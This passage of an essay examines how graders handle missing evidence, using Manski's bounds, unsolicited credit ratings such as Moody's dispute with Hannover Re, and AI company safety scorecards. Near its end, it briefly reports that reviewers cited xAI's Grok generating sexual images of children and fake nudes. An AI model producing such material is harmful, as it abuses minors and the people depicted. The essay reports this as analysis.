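Researchers often get a single number by assuming that the missing answers resemble the ones they have, which gives a grade of 70 in the example. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment, and it is even less credible when a company chooses what to withhold. Significance's *How to communicate the uncertainty in economic statistics* quotes an American census document about a housing survey that fills most missing answers by copying one from a similar household. According to the document, the Census Bureau doesn't know how close the copied values are to the real ones. A grader who fills a company's gaps with its competitors'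 average likewise doesn't know how close that average is to the company's real results.

Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, a principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He recommends starting with the widest bounds and then seeing how far each plausible assumption narrows them.

The bounds may be too wide to help anyone. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later decided that its figures for possible error were too large to be useful. A range of 42 to 82 is open to the same objection. Manski thinks that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like.

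Even a wide range can be useful next to a single number. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on estimating local public opinion, points out that the wider the bounds, the stronger the assumptions a researcher needs to arrive at one figure. If a grader prints 62 beside a range of 42 to 82, readers can see how much the 62 depends on the grader's assumptions. A range of 60 to 64 would show that those assumptions matter little.

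### Four hard cases

A company may refuse to describe its defence against biological misuse because the description would help attackers. Giving the company a 0 would punish responsible behaviour and might tempt it to publish something dangerous. Under the audit standard, an auditor who can't carry out one procedure but can get enough evidence from another has no gap to report. A grader can likewise score a secret defence on the results of attacks against it.

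If those results are secret too, the grader should publish a range and the company's reason for withholding them. In its transparency index, Stanford CRFM marked the details of Google's training data "Not disclosed" but noted that Google had explained why.

A small developer may have withheld nothing, because it never ran the tests. If the four criteria are about its testing, all four score 0 and the grade is 42 under every rule. If they are about the model itself, the range is still 42 to 82.

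Knowing why some results are missing can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies an HIV survey in Malawi that lacked results for some people. Some results were missing because of careless data collection, and others because people had moved away. The paper assumes that these reasons were unrelated to whether the people had HIV, which narrows the range even with no assumption about the other missing results.

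Suppose the small developer clearly couldn't afford two of the four missing tests, and the grader expects those two to score 70, like the visible criteria. The range then shrinks to 56–76. The grader should check that the developer really lacked the money, since a developer could also claim this to avoid a test it expected its model to fail.

Evaluators need a different assumption when a company discloses only its successes. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) shows in one example that an assumption about the direction of the bias can greatly narrow the bounds. If the company's withheld criteria score no better on average than its visible ones, the range narrows from 42–82 to 42–70. If the worst visible criterion scored 55 and no withheld one scored higher, the range narrows to 42–64.

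The case for a best estimate of 50 is much weaker here. If the withheld scores are spread evenly between 0 and 55, the true grade averages 53. The conservative grade is then 11 points too low, and the best-estimate grade of 62 is 9 points too high. The conservative grade is almost as accurate and gives the company a much better reason to disclose. But the grader needs some evidence that the company is being selective, such as the company having published full results for an earlier model but only the good ones for this model.

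Finally, suppose a buyer has to choose between two AI products today. The first comes from the company in the example, and its grade could be anywhere from 42 to 82. The second comes from a rival that discloses everything and scores 60. Assume the grade measures everything the buyer cares about. Manski describes three ways to decide.

- Expected value. The buyer guesses the missing scores and picks the higher average. With a guess of 50, the first product wins by 62 to 60. With a guess of 33, it loses by 55 to 60.

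- Maximin. The buyer picks the product with the better worst case, which is the rival's, by 60 to 42. This is the same as comparing conservative grades.

- Minimax regret. The buyer asks how far each choice could fall short of the other one. Choosing the first product could cost 18 points, if it turns out to deserve 42. Choosing the rival could cost 22, if the first product turns out to deserve 82. The buyer therefore chooses the first product.

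With two products, minimax regret always amounts to comparing the midpoints of their ranges. A buyer who can use both can do better by splitting the work. Manski's formula assigns 45% of the work to the rival and 55% to the first company, which cuts the largest possible regret from 18 points to about 10.

Maximin seems the better choice for a product that could cause serious harm. Minimax regret gives a missed gain in safety the same weight as an equal shortfall in safety, and few people responsible for preventing a disaster would agree with that weighting. Splitting the work between products also doesn't help if one failure of either product would be disastrous.

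### Which rule fits which use

A public scorecard should normally publish a range because it has many kinds of readers. Cautious readers can use the bottom as a conservative grade, and others can add their own guesses about the missing evidence. Companies will be tempted to advertise the top of the range, but the scorecard can counter this by ranking them by the bottom. A company's bottom grade rises whenever it discloses an item that scores above 0, and publishing the range avoids presenting 42 as a best guess. A company could still complain that it ranks too low, but the published range already allows for everything it says about itself.

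A conservative grade on its own suits decisions about whether to permit something, such as the release of a dangerous model, when a wrong approval would be much worse than a delay. It is fair only if the company can show the grader the evidence in confidence. Otherwise, a company with an excellent secret safeguard cannot get approval.

Best-estimate grades suit insurers, investors and government planners, who lose money or make worse plans if they err in either direction. Their estimates should take a company's silence into account, and companies will find them harder to exploit if the grader keeps them private. Shlegeris similarly distinguishes pressuring companies from informing stakeholders. He thinks making companies easy to compare helps to pressure them, but may get in the way of informing stakeholders if the grader relies on private evidence, because companies then have more to lose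 by sharing it.

Declining to give a grade makes sense when the missing evidence could change the decision and no credible assumption settles it. The grader should still list the company and give the reason, or companies could easily avoid attention by refusing access. Often, though, a grader can reach a verdict without the missing evidence. If the company's possible scores range from 42 to 82, it passes when the pass mark is 40 and fails when it is 85, however it would have scored on the four withheld criteria.

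## Credit ratings made without the borrower's cooperation

Credit rating agencies have long graded companies on partial evidence. Unlike most graders, they can check after a few years which borrowers failed to repay. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and lower, and investors call debt graded BB or lower "junk". Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. Moody's, a rival agency, uses a similar scale with different symbols, and its Baa1 is equivalent to S&P's BBB+.

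Borrowers usually request and pay for their ratings. An agency issues an unsolicited rating without a request, and often without any help from the borrower. Estimates of how common these ratings are vary widely. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2012) cites research that puts them at 20–30% of ratings of international borrowers between 2000 and 2005, and itself finds about 10% in S&P's data for 2004 to 2011. Moody's told the Washington Post in 2004 that less than 1% of its ratings were unsolicited. But company officials and bankers told the newspaper that such ratings look rare because most borrowers agree to pay rather than risk a weak unsolicited rating (article reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-465*).

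### What the agency sees

Hannover Re, a German company that insures other insurers, had solicited and unsolicited ratings at the same time. According to a company press statement (Hannover Re, 2002), its managers showed S&P and AM Best, an agency that specialises in insurers, normally confidential business plans, strategic objectives and expectations about future developments. The two agencies also learned about the quality of the company's loss reserves, the money it sets aside for claims. Moody's, whose rating was unsolicited, worked from public information and quantitative assessments.

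Published accounts show how large an insurer's reserves are, but an analyst needs internal data to judge whether they are large enough. Accounts also describe the past year, so an analyst who hasn't seen a company's plans knows less about the years in which its debts fall due.

Agencies eventually began to label ratings made from public evidence. S&P started adding "pi", for public information, in 1996, according to an early draft of Behr and Güttler's *Does the Stock Market react to Unsolicited Ratings?*. AM Best used "pd", for public data. Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency, started to disclose which ratings were unsolicited in 2000 and 2001, but only in the announcements that accompanied them. Moody's press release for its first rating of Hannover Re, in 1998, did not mention that the insurer hadn't cooperated. Greg Root, who had worked at three agencies, told the Post that investors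 assume a rating involves non-public information and continuing talks with the company.

The "pi" and "pd" labels corrected that assumption, but they didn't show how the agency had handled the missing evidence. A reader who saw BBBpi could not tell whether BBB was the agency's best guess or a cautious grade for a company that probably deserved better.

### Evidence that unsolicited ratings are lower

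*Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?* (Poon, 2003) compared S&P's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. The unsolicited ratings were lower, but the firms that had not asked to be rated also had weaker finances. Poon concluded that this difference could explain the gap in the sample as a whole, but not among Japanese firms, whose unsolicited ratings were still lower after she controlled for country risk and key financial characteristics.

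Comparing firms with similar accounts can mislead, because firms choose whether to request a rating and may do so for reasons the accounts don't show. In *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, Poon and Chan (2010) tried to correct for this in S&P's ratings of non-financial firms from 1998 to 2003. They used an instrumental-variable method, which relies on factors that affect whether a firm requests a rating but have no direct effect on the grade. Larger and more profitable firms were more likely to request a rating, and firms with more debt were less likely. After the correction, they still found somewhat lower ratings among firms that hadn't requested one.

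The evidence that unsolicited ratings are lower is clearer for banks. Van Roy (2006), in *Is there a difference between solicited and unsolicited bank ratings*, studied Asian banks rated by Fitch. Unsolicited ratings were lower even after he accounted for observable differences between the banks, and he found little evidence that this was because better banks chose to request ratings. He attributed the gap to Fitch's reliance on public information for unsolicited ratings, which made it more conservative. Van Roy (2013) added a sample of banks rated by S&P and reached the same conclusion.

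Gibert (2020) points out in *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings* that national governments with unsolicited ratings are, as a group, stronger borrowers than those with solicited ones. One plausible reason is that a government with an excellent reputation can borrow cheaply without paying an agency. A borrower may therefore refuse to cooperate because it is weak or because it is strong enough not to care, so a grader who treats every refusal as a bad sign will sometimes mistake a strong borrower for a weak one.

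### Weak borrowers or cautious agencies

The simplest explanation for the gap is that weak companies don't ask for ratings they expect to be bad. Unsolicited ratings would then be lower because the companies are worse, and there would be no bias to correct. This is the economists' argument about silence, applied to lending. Statistical controls can't completely rule out this explanation, because if two companies have identical accounts, the one with better confidential forecasts has more reason to cooperate.

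A rating agency may grade a borrower lower because it has too little information. Some of this marking down is accurate. Suppose that each year 0.1% of companies graded A default, 0.2% of those graded BBB, and 1% of those graded BB. A company's public accounts make it look like a BBB, but the agency thinks it is equally likely to be an A or a BB. Its chance of default is then the average of 0.1% and 1%, which is 0.55%, nearly three times the rate for BBB. The agency should grade it lower than BBB, even though the company is equally likely to be better or worse than it looks, because default rates rise more and more steeply towards the bottom of the scale.

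An agency could go further and give the company a conservative grade of BB or B, to protect itself from the embarrassment of a default it didn't foresee. Van Roy's finding fits both kinds of caution, because both give a bank rated on public information a lower grade than a similar bank that shared private information with the agency.

### The allegation of punishment

Many borrowers suspected that agencies used unsolicited ratings to pressure them into paying. Moody's approached Hannover Re in 1998, and Herbert Haas, then the insurer's finance chief, recalled a Moody's official telling him that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover Re declined. Within weeks, Moody's published an unsolicited rating of Aa2 for the insurer's financial strength, one notch below S&P's rating.

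Moody's lowered the insurer's rating by one notch around the start of 2001. That autumn the insurer's chairman turned down another sales pitch, and two months later Moody's cut the rating by two more notches. In March 2003 it cut the rating by another two notches, to Baa1, and lowered the company's debt by three notches to junk. The share price fell 10%. S&P still rated the insurer AA, five notches above Moody's rating.

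The sequence of events suggests that Moody's punished Hannover Re for refusing to pay, but the evidence is mixed. An analyst at the bank UBS wrote that no new public information justified a three-notch cut, and an AM Best executive thought that Moody's was using unsolicited ratings to win customers. However, AM Best competes with Moody's, and Haas was recalling a conversation from six years earlier on behalf of a company with a grievance. Moody's first rating was also close to S&P's, even though Hannover Re had just refused to pay, which makes punishment seem less likely.

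Moody's attributed the 2003 cut to the large sums that other reinsurers owed Hannover Re. Hannover Re (2003) replied that companies rated A or higher by S&P owed 89% of this money. Hannover Re also blamed Moody's pessimism about the whole insurance industry, which would have affected insurers that paid Moody's for ratings too. By November 2004 Moody's had raised Hannover Re's outlook from negative to positive, and Insurance Post's *Moody's upgrades Hannover Re* reports a later upgrade.

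The case is hard to interpret because Hannover Re withheld both payment and confidential information. In Europe, Moody's would invite a company to take part in its rating and say that it could rate the company without its help if necessary. Bruce Jones, a former Moody's official who had moved to a small rival, told the Post that the invitation was a way to get through the door and send a bill. If a company declined and received a low grade, Moody's could have been penalizing it for not paying, or could have graded it lower because it hadn't seen the company's plans. The same problem affects nearly all the statistical studies, since the borrowers who paid were usually also the ones who shared confidential information.

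### A threat that nobody carries out

Fulghieri and colleagues show that an agency could profit from the threat of a bad rating without ever publishing an unfair one. Their model has a single agency and a series of companies that need to finance projects. The agency can misreport what it knows about a company's quality. Good projects succeed with some probability and bad ones always fail. Investors can't observe how the agency chooses its grades, so they judge it by whether the companies it rated highly repay.

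The most a company will pay for a good rating depends on what happens if it refuses. Suppose a good company is worth 100 with a favourable rating and 80 with none, so the agency can charge it up to 20. If refusal would instead bring an unfavourable unsolicited rating and reduce the company's value to 65, the agency can charge up to 35.

A threat like this only works if companies believe it. The agency earns no fee from an unsolicited rating, but an unfavourable one improves its reputation by showing investors that it doesn't give everyone a good grade in return for a fee. The agency would therefore gain by carrying out the threat, and companies know it. Good companies pay the fee, so the companies left with unsolicited ratings are weak ones that deserve their low grades.

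In the model, unsolicited ratings are lower on average than solicited ones but have no downward bias. The threat of an unsolicited rating could raise or lower the overall quality of ratings, depending on how much it raises fees. If fees rise only slightly, the agency becomes stricter because it has more to gain from its reputation, but if they rise a lot, it becomes more willing to sell good ratings to bad companies.

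Hannover Re doesn't fit the model well. In the model a good company always pays, but Haas said the insurer's chairman refused on principle, even after Haas had advised him to give in. Hannover Re also had two high ratings from other agencies, while the model has only one agency. If the insurer was as sound as S&P believed, the case may show what happens when a good company refuses to give in to an agency's threat.

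### What default records can distinguish

The obvious way to test unsolicited ratings is to compare default rates among borrowers with the same grade. If companies with an unsolicited BB default about as often as companies with a solicited BB, the unsolicited grades are accurate. If they default less often, the agency graded them too harshly.

| Why unsolicited ratings are lower | Defaults compared with solicited borrowers of the same grade |
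|---|---|
| Weak borrowers don't ask for ratings | About the same |
| The agency allows accurately for what it can't see | About the same |
| The agency threatens, and good borrowers pay | About the same |
| The agency is too cautious | Fewer |
| The agency punishes borrowers who don't pay | Fewer |

Default records can show whether ratings made without the borrower's cooperation are too low, but not whether the agency was being too cautious or deliberately punishing the borrower. They also can't distinguish an honest agency from one that collects higher fees by threatening its customers.

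The results differ between kinds of borrower. Fulghieri and colleagues report that in 2004 Gan found no significant difference in later performance between issuers with solicited and unsolicited ratings. Gan therefore rejected the punishment explanation in favour of self-selection. Before 2004, agencies typically did not disclose which American ratings were unsolicited, so Gan inferred this from the fees issuers paid. Any mistakes would have mixed the two groups and made a real difference harder to detect.

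Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), in *Rating opaque borrowers*, examined defaults among borrowers outside the United States from 1996 to 2006. For banks, they found strong evidence that agencies were too conservative. According to Gibert's summary, banks with unsolicited ratings later defaulted less often. For industrial firms, conservatism may have played a part, but Bannier and colleagues could not fully reject self-selection. They could not reject it for insurers either, and had too little data to go further.

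Data is often scarce because defaults are uncommon at most grades. Suppose an agency has given BB to 100 companies that didn't cooperate. At the default rates used above, about 10 of them should default over ten years if the grade is right, but only about 2 if they deserved BBB, which is an easy difference to see. With 20 companies over five years, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.2. The chance of no defaults is then 37% if the grade is right and 82% if the companies deserved BBB, so a record without defaults would be weak evidence that the grade was too harsh.

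Even the result for banks should be read with caution, because governments often rescue failing banks, and a rescued bank may never default however weak it was. If the unsolicited ratings were concentrated in countries where rescues were common, those banks would look safer than they were, and the agency would seem more biased against them than it was. A harsh rating can also cause the failure it predicts by raising the interest a company has to pay, which would hide some of the agency's bias.

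### Borrowers that started paying

A better test might follow the same company from an unsolicited rating to a solicited one, but the evidence is thin. Behr and Güttler identified 238 companies that made this change at S&P between 1996 and 2005, but after they removed those without usable share prices or with overlapping rating news, only 55 remained. Of these, 60% were Japanese and 60% were financial firms.

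About 25 of the 55 companies received an upgrade. Share prices did not react unusually to the upgrades, which Behr and Güttler take as a sign that investors had expected them. Shares of companies whose ratings stayed the same did worse than those of upgraded companies. This suggests that investors thought S&P's unsolicited ratings were too low and were disappointed when cooperation did not raise them.

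An upgrade still doesn't show why the earlier rating was low. The agency could have been cautious until it saw the company's plans, or punitive until it received the fee. Companies are also most likely to request a rating when they have good news to share. According to the Post, a client could pay an extra $50,000 for a confidential first rating, so some companies could learn the likely result before making anything public. Companies that expected bad news would be missing from the sample.

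Behr and Güttler also studied how share prices moved after S&P first gave a company an unsolicited rating. Across 229 companies, prices fell by an average of 1.4% relative to the local market over roughly the next three weeks. The fall was barely distinguishable from chance, and over a longer period that began three weeks before the announcement it was not distinguishable at all. A fall would be odd if the ratings contained only public information, but investors may have learned something from S&P's analysis of public facts, or expected the low rating to make borrowing more expensive.

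To separate the effect of paying for a rating from the effect of giving the agency access to internal records, researchers would need companies that did only one of the two. Such companies are rare, and until recently readers often had no way to identify them.

### The European disclosure rule

European law now requires agencies to report some of this information. Article 10(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) requires an agency to identify an unsolicited rating as unsolicited. As adopted, the article also requires the agency to state prominently in the rating whether the company took part in the process, and whether the agency had access to the company's accounts and other relevant internal documents. The agency must also publish its policies on unsolicited ratings.

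The European rule is more useful than a single label such as "pi" because it separates three facts that are easy to confuse: whether the company asked for the rating, whether it spoke to the analysts, and whether it showed them internal documents. One company might not have asked for a rating but still have met the analysts and shown them its budget. Another might have answered a few questions but kept its documents private. The rule lets readers tell these two cases apart.

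The required statements are still crude. Access to "relevant internal documents" could mean one board paper or a year of forecasts, and the agency doesn't have to say whether the missing documents would probably have changed the grade. The rule also doesn't stop an agency from grading uncooperative companies harshly, but it lets investors see which ratings to be careful with, and over time it gives researchers cleaner data for checking those ratings.

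### Why AI grades are harder to check

An agency that rates thousands of borrowers sees defaults regularly and can learn whether it has been too harsh. If borrowers with unsolicited BB ratings keep defaulting only as often as BBB borrowers, the agency can raise those ratings, and investors can adjust for the difference themselves if it doesn't. A grader of AI companies can't check its grades against catastrophic failures in this way, because they don't happen regularly.

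Suppose nine AI companies all have the same yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, either 1% or 0.1%, and a grader thinks the two figures equally likely. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that is about 40% if the higher figure is right and about 91% if the lower one is, so the grader should now put the probability of the lower figure at about 69%, up from 50%. Ten years of observation would do little to settle a tenfold difference in risk. The models would also have changed many times in those years, so the early part of the record might be weak evidence about the latest ones. If a catastrophe did happen, the grader would learn that the risk was probably higher, but only after great harm had been done.

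AI evaluators also have weaker public evidence than credit analysts do. An analyst who rates an uncooperative borrower usually starts from independently audited accounts that follow standard rules, but two AI companies may describe the same safeguard in their system cards in ways that can't be compared.

Graders can check their grades against smaller failures, such as outsiders breaking a safeguard or a model leaking private data. These happen often enough to show whether companies with low grades fail more often. But a company could be good at preventing everyday failures and poor at guarding against a rare disaster, in which case checking its grade against small failures would make the grade seem more reliable than it is.

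## Scorecards of AI companies built on public evidence

Scorecards of AI companies have the same gaps as credit ratings made without the borrower's help. Evaluators score unanswered questions in different ways, and a low score often doesn't show whether a company does something badly or just doesn't disclose it.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Each indicator is a topic, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release or whether it pays people who find flaws in the model. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey they sent out in April. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator.

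Seven experts in AI research and governance then read the sheets. The indicators fall into six domains, and each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters into numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, and averaged them to score each company in each domain. The average of a company's six domain scores is its overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

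Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, but every domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weigh indicators equally, each governance indicator is worth 4.2% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator 1.7%. Missing evidence about whistleblowing can therefore lower a company's score more than missing evidence about its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models.

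The institute has no single rule for such gaps. It was strictest in an analysis of whistleblowing policies, where staff rated 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10 and gave a 0 if they had no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its rules in the survey and averaged 5.6, close to the 5.7 that Anthropic got for a published policy. Z.ai, a Chinese company, answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, and scored 0.0. It would have got the same score whether it had no policy or a decent one it didn't want to discuss.

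Some of the zeros probably reflect missing evidence. All nine companies scored 0 on whether they have a secure system that stores whistleblowers' reports and records who handled them. It would be surprising if neither Google nor Meta had such a system, since both are huge companies with large legal departments. More likely, the institute saw no document or survey answer that described one.

Reviewers grading a whole domain don't have to score missing evidence as a zero, and they disagreed about how to treat it. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the disagreement affected the results.

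Where the grading sheets lack evidence about a company, they sometimes cite legal requirements instead. Under incident reporting, the entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud summarise Chinese rules that require AI providers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities, but don't describe anything the companies did. The entry for Mistral records only that staff found no information, even though Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which also requires incident reports. The sheet summarises that code separately, so a reviewer could still give Mistral credit for signing it, but would have to notice that the code applies to incident reporting.

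The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose. It tried to reduce this problem by choosing indicators on which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. This makes the grades more reliable for the topics they cover, but companies can keep a topic out of the index if they all stay silent about it.

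### Whether silence cost xAI its place

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition of the index and fell from fourth place to seventh.

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that didn't. The same pattern appeared in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute received answers from xAI but not from Meta. Answering may have raised the scores, but companies with good practices also have more to gain from describing them, so the pattern could appear even if reviewers ignored the survey.

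Following each company from one edition to the next is more informative. Mistral is missing from the table because it was new to the scorecard in 2026.

| Company | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 | 2025 score | 2026 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
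| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Meta's score rose when it started answering the survey and xAI's fell when it stopped, which is consistent with participation affecting scores. DeepSeek's score fell slightly further than xAI's, though it didn't answer in either year. Scores fell by an average of 0.30 at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the three low-scoring companies whose survey participation didn't change. If xAI's score would have fallen that far anyway, the remaining 0.22 of its drop includes the effect of not answering and of anything else specific to xAI. This figure is rough because the comparison group has only three companies.

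The direct penalty for not answering the survey is even smaller, because answering is only one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, lowering xAI from an A to an F on that one would reduce its domain score by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07, which would not have changed its rank. The institute also still used xAI's 2025 survey answers in the whistleblowing analysis.

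xAI, which did not answer the survey, had its biggest drops in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F. The missing answers could have contributed to the governance grade, since nearly half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which belongs to that domain. However, Z.ai answered the survey and still dropped from C- to D in information sharing and from D to F in governance. Something other than a missing response must have lowered Z.ai's grades, and it may have lowered xAI's too. One possibility is the change in the panel, which lost two reviewers and gained one between the editions.

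Reviewers also cited reports that xAI's Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale, and that people had used it to make fake nudes, including of minors. They noted that xAI's safety framework doesn't say who makes decisions, or what happens to a release if a model crosses a danger threshold. They criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its model can do AI research, and for showing no sign of having a substantial safety team.

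The last two complaints are partly about missing disclosure, since xAI may have tests and staff that it hasn't described. The evidence in the reports about images, by contrast, came from outside the company. But xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, and an F covers every score below 0.7, so readers can't tell how much further the reports lowered the score.

Z.ai, which answered the survey, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87. They got the same letter grade in five of the six domains. In governance, Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai got an F. Answering evidently didn't help Z.ai much, though it might have scored even lower if it hadn't answered. A company with better practices to describe might gain more, as Google did on whistleblowing.

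Silence probably lowered xAI's score a little, but it is unlikely to explain most of the fall. xAI would have lost one of the three places anyway, because Meta's new score of 1.32 is higher than even xAI's old one. The other two are less certain, since adding back the whole unexplained 0.22 would put xAI at 0.87, level with Alibaba Cloud and just behind Z.ai. When scores are this close, a small penalty for silence can change a company's rank, so the scores are more informative than the ranks.

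### Ratings of published safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI has a narrower scorecard, which grades the safety frameworks that companies publish. It looks at how well a framework identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for acting on them, what safeguards the company promises, and who in the company is responsible. TIME reported in July 2025 that Anthropic scored highest with 35% and Google DeepMind scored 20%. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety-frameworks domain, but its own reviewers decide the grades.

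Google DeepMind's score of 20% means that it earned a fifth of the available marks for the risk management it had described in public, not that it does a fifth of the safety work it should. The company's complaint that such reports miss some of its safety efforts is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of how safe it is, but a weak objection to using the score to grade its public commitments, because outsiders can't hold a company to a procedure it has never announced.

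It is just as easy to grade a company too highly, since it can publish a good policy and not follow it. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signs it from criticising the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways. A company can also rewrite a policy after a grader has given it credit for the original. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or cancelled promises to pause development if their models approach certain danger levels.

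A grader of public documents has to guess less, because a company that has published no framework deserves the lowest mark. Four of the nine companies in the index have published none. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F in the framework domain, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Crediting those teams is reasonable when grading a company's risk management, but it makes little sense when grading its framework.

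### What a zero means in the White House study

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI that the White House had drawn up. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies using only what they themselves had published by the end of 2024 about keeping these commitments. The paper splits the commitments into 30 indicators, each scored 1 or 0. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%.

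The companies did worst on protecting model weights. This commitment has three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average score of 17% and lists 11 companies with a score of zero, including Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia.

The detailed score table gives an average of 23% and only ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. It gets full marks in the table because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models and so has no frontier model weights to protect. Counting Palantir as a zero brings the average back to 17% and lowers the company's overall score from 47% to 37%.

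Nor does a zero mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected. The researchers gave a 0 whenever their search didn't find enough public evidence, either because the documents were too vague or because they found none. Their notes show how different the cases behind the zeros were:

- IBM sells relevant security services to its clients, but doesn't clearly say that it uses them when it trains its own models. The researchers make the same point about Nvidia.

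- Cohere says that only employees who need it for their work can reach its cloud systems, but doesn't mention model weights.

- Meta said that it intended to detect insider threats, but gave no evidence that it had started.

- For Adobe, the researchers found no relevant evidence at all.

IBM probably uses at least some of the security it sells, but that doesn't prove its model weights are safe. Adobe could have excellent security or almost none. All four companies get the same score because the researchers measured what each had shown the public.

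The companies also hadn't promised to show the public much. Only one of the eight commitments is about public reporting, so a company could keep its promise to secure its weights and still score zero on that commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. They still think it is fair to judge such prominent public promises on public evidence. Each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, which suggests the others could say more without helping thieves. Their argument is a good reason to criticise the companies for saying so little, but it doesn't show that any of them has poor security.

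Suppose that 12 of the 16 companies strictly limit access to their model weights, but only four of the 12 publish evidence of it. The average score on that indicator is 25%, while the true share of companies with strict limits is 75%. Twelve companies get a zero, although eight of them have strict limits. The scores would be the same if far fewer companies had them.

Scores of 1 can also mislead. Companies lost points for questions they didn't answer, but the researchers usually gave them full marks on commitments about products they didn't make. Labelling AI-generated sound and images therefore got the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92%, although the eight companies whose models could produce such material averaged 84%. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came from this rule.

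The researchers also gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They blame the vague wording of the commitments for much of the difficulty in scoring. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores.

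### AI Lab Watch and Google's security

AI Lab Watch gave Google a low security grade because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the site less credible as a result. Buck Shlegeris, who reported their reaction, doesn't say how many there were or whether they rejected the site's other grades. But employees can press a company to change in ways that outsiders can't, so losing their trust could seriously weaken a scorecard meant to influence companies.

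Stein-Perlman, the site's author, agreed that his criteria missed some strengths of Google's security. He told one critic that a company's security was hard to assess with objective criteria and public information. He had put warnings about this in several places on the site, including the homepage. He also asked for suggestions for criteria that would give Google credit for these strengths.

The critic said that Google used physical security keys, small devices that staff need to log in, and that some other companies didn't do even this reliably. The critic wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like, though. Security keys would be a sensible item because a company can disclose that it uses them without helping an attacker much. But they are a basic precaution, and a company that requires them could still be unable to stop a government from stealing its model weights. A checklist limited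 to items that are safe to disclose may therefore miss the defences that matter most against the strongest attackers.

Stein-Perlman's homepage warnings were honest, but they didn't solve the problem. A reader who sees a low grade under the heading "security" will still take it as a judgement of the company's security. If the heading had been "security disclosure", the same grade would have been accurate, and Google's staff would have had much less to complain about. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard, scores what developers disclose, and its name makes that clear.

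Many readers want to know which company's model weights are safest, and they can't learn that from a grade for disclosure. A scorecard could give each company two entries, one for what it has disclosed and one for what the grader believes about its practice. Google DeepMind and xAI would both have got low marks for disclosure of security evidence, and Stein-Perlman could have put his very different opinions of their claims in the second entry. Google's staff could then have disputed his opinion of their company without having to reject the whole scorecard.

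Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, so a company that has disclosed more about its security since then gets no credit for it in the site's grades. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of technical safety research in its index, but adds work published after that date.

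## What limited access does to a test result

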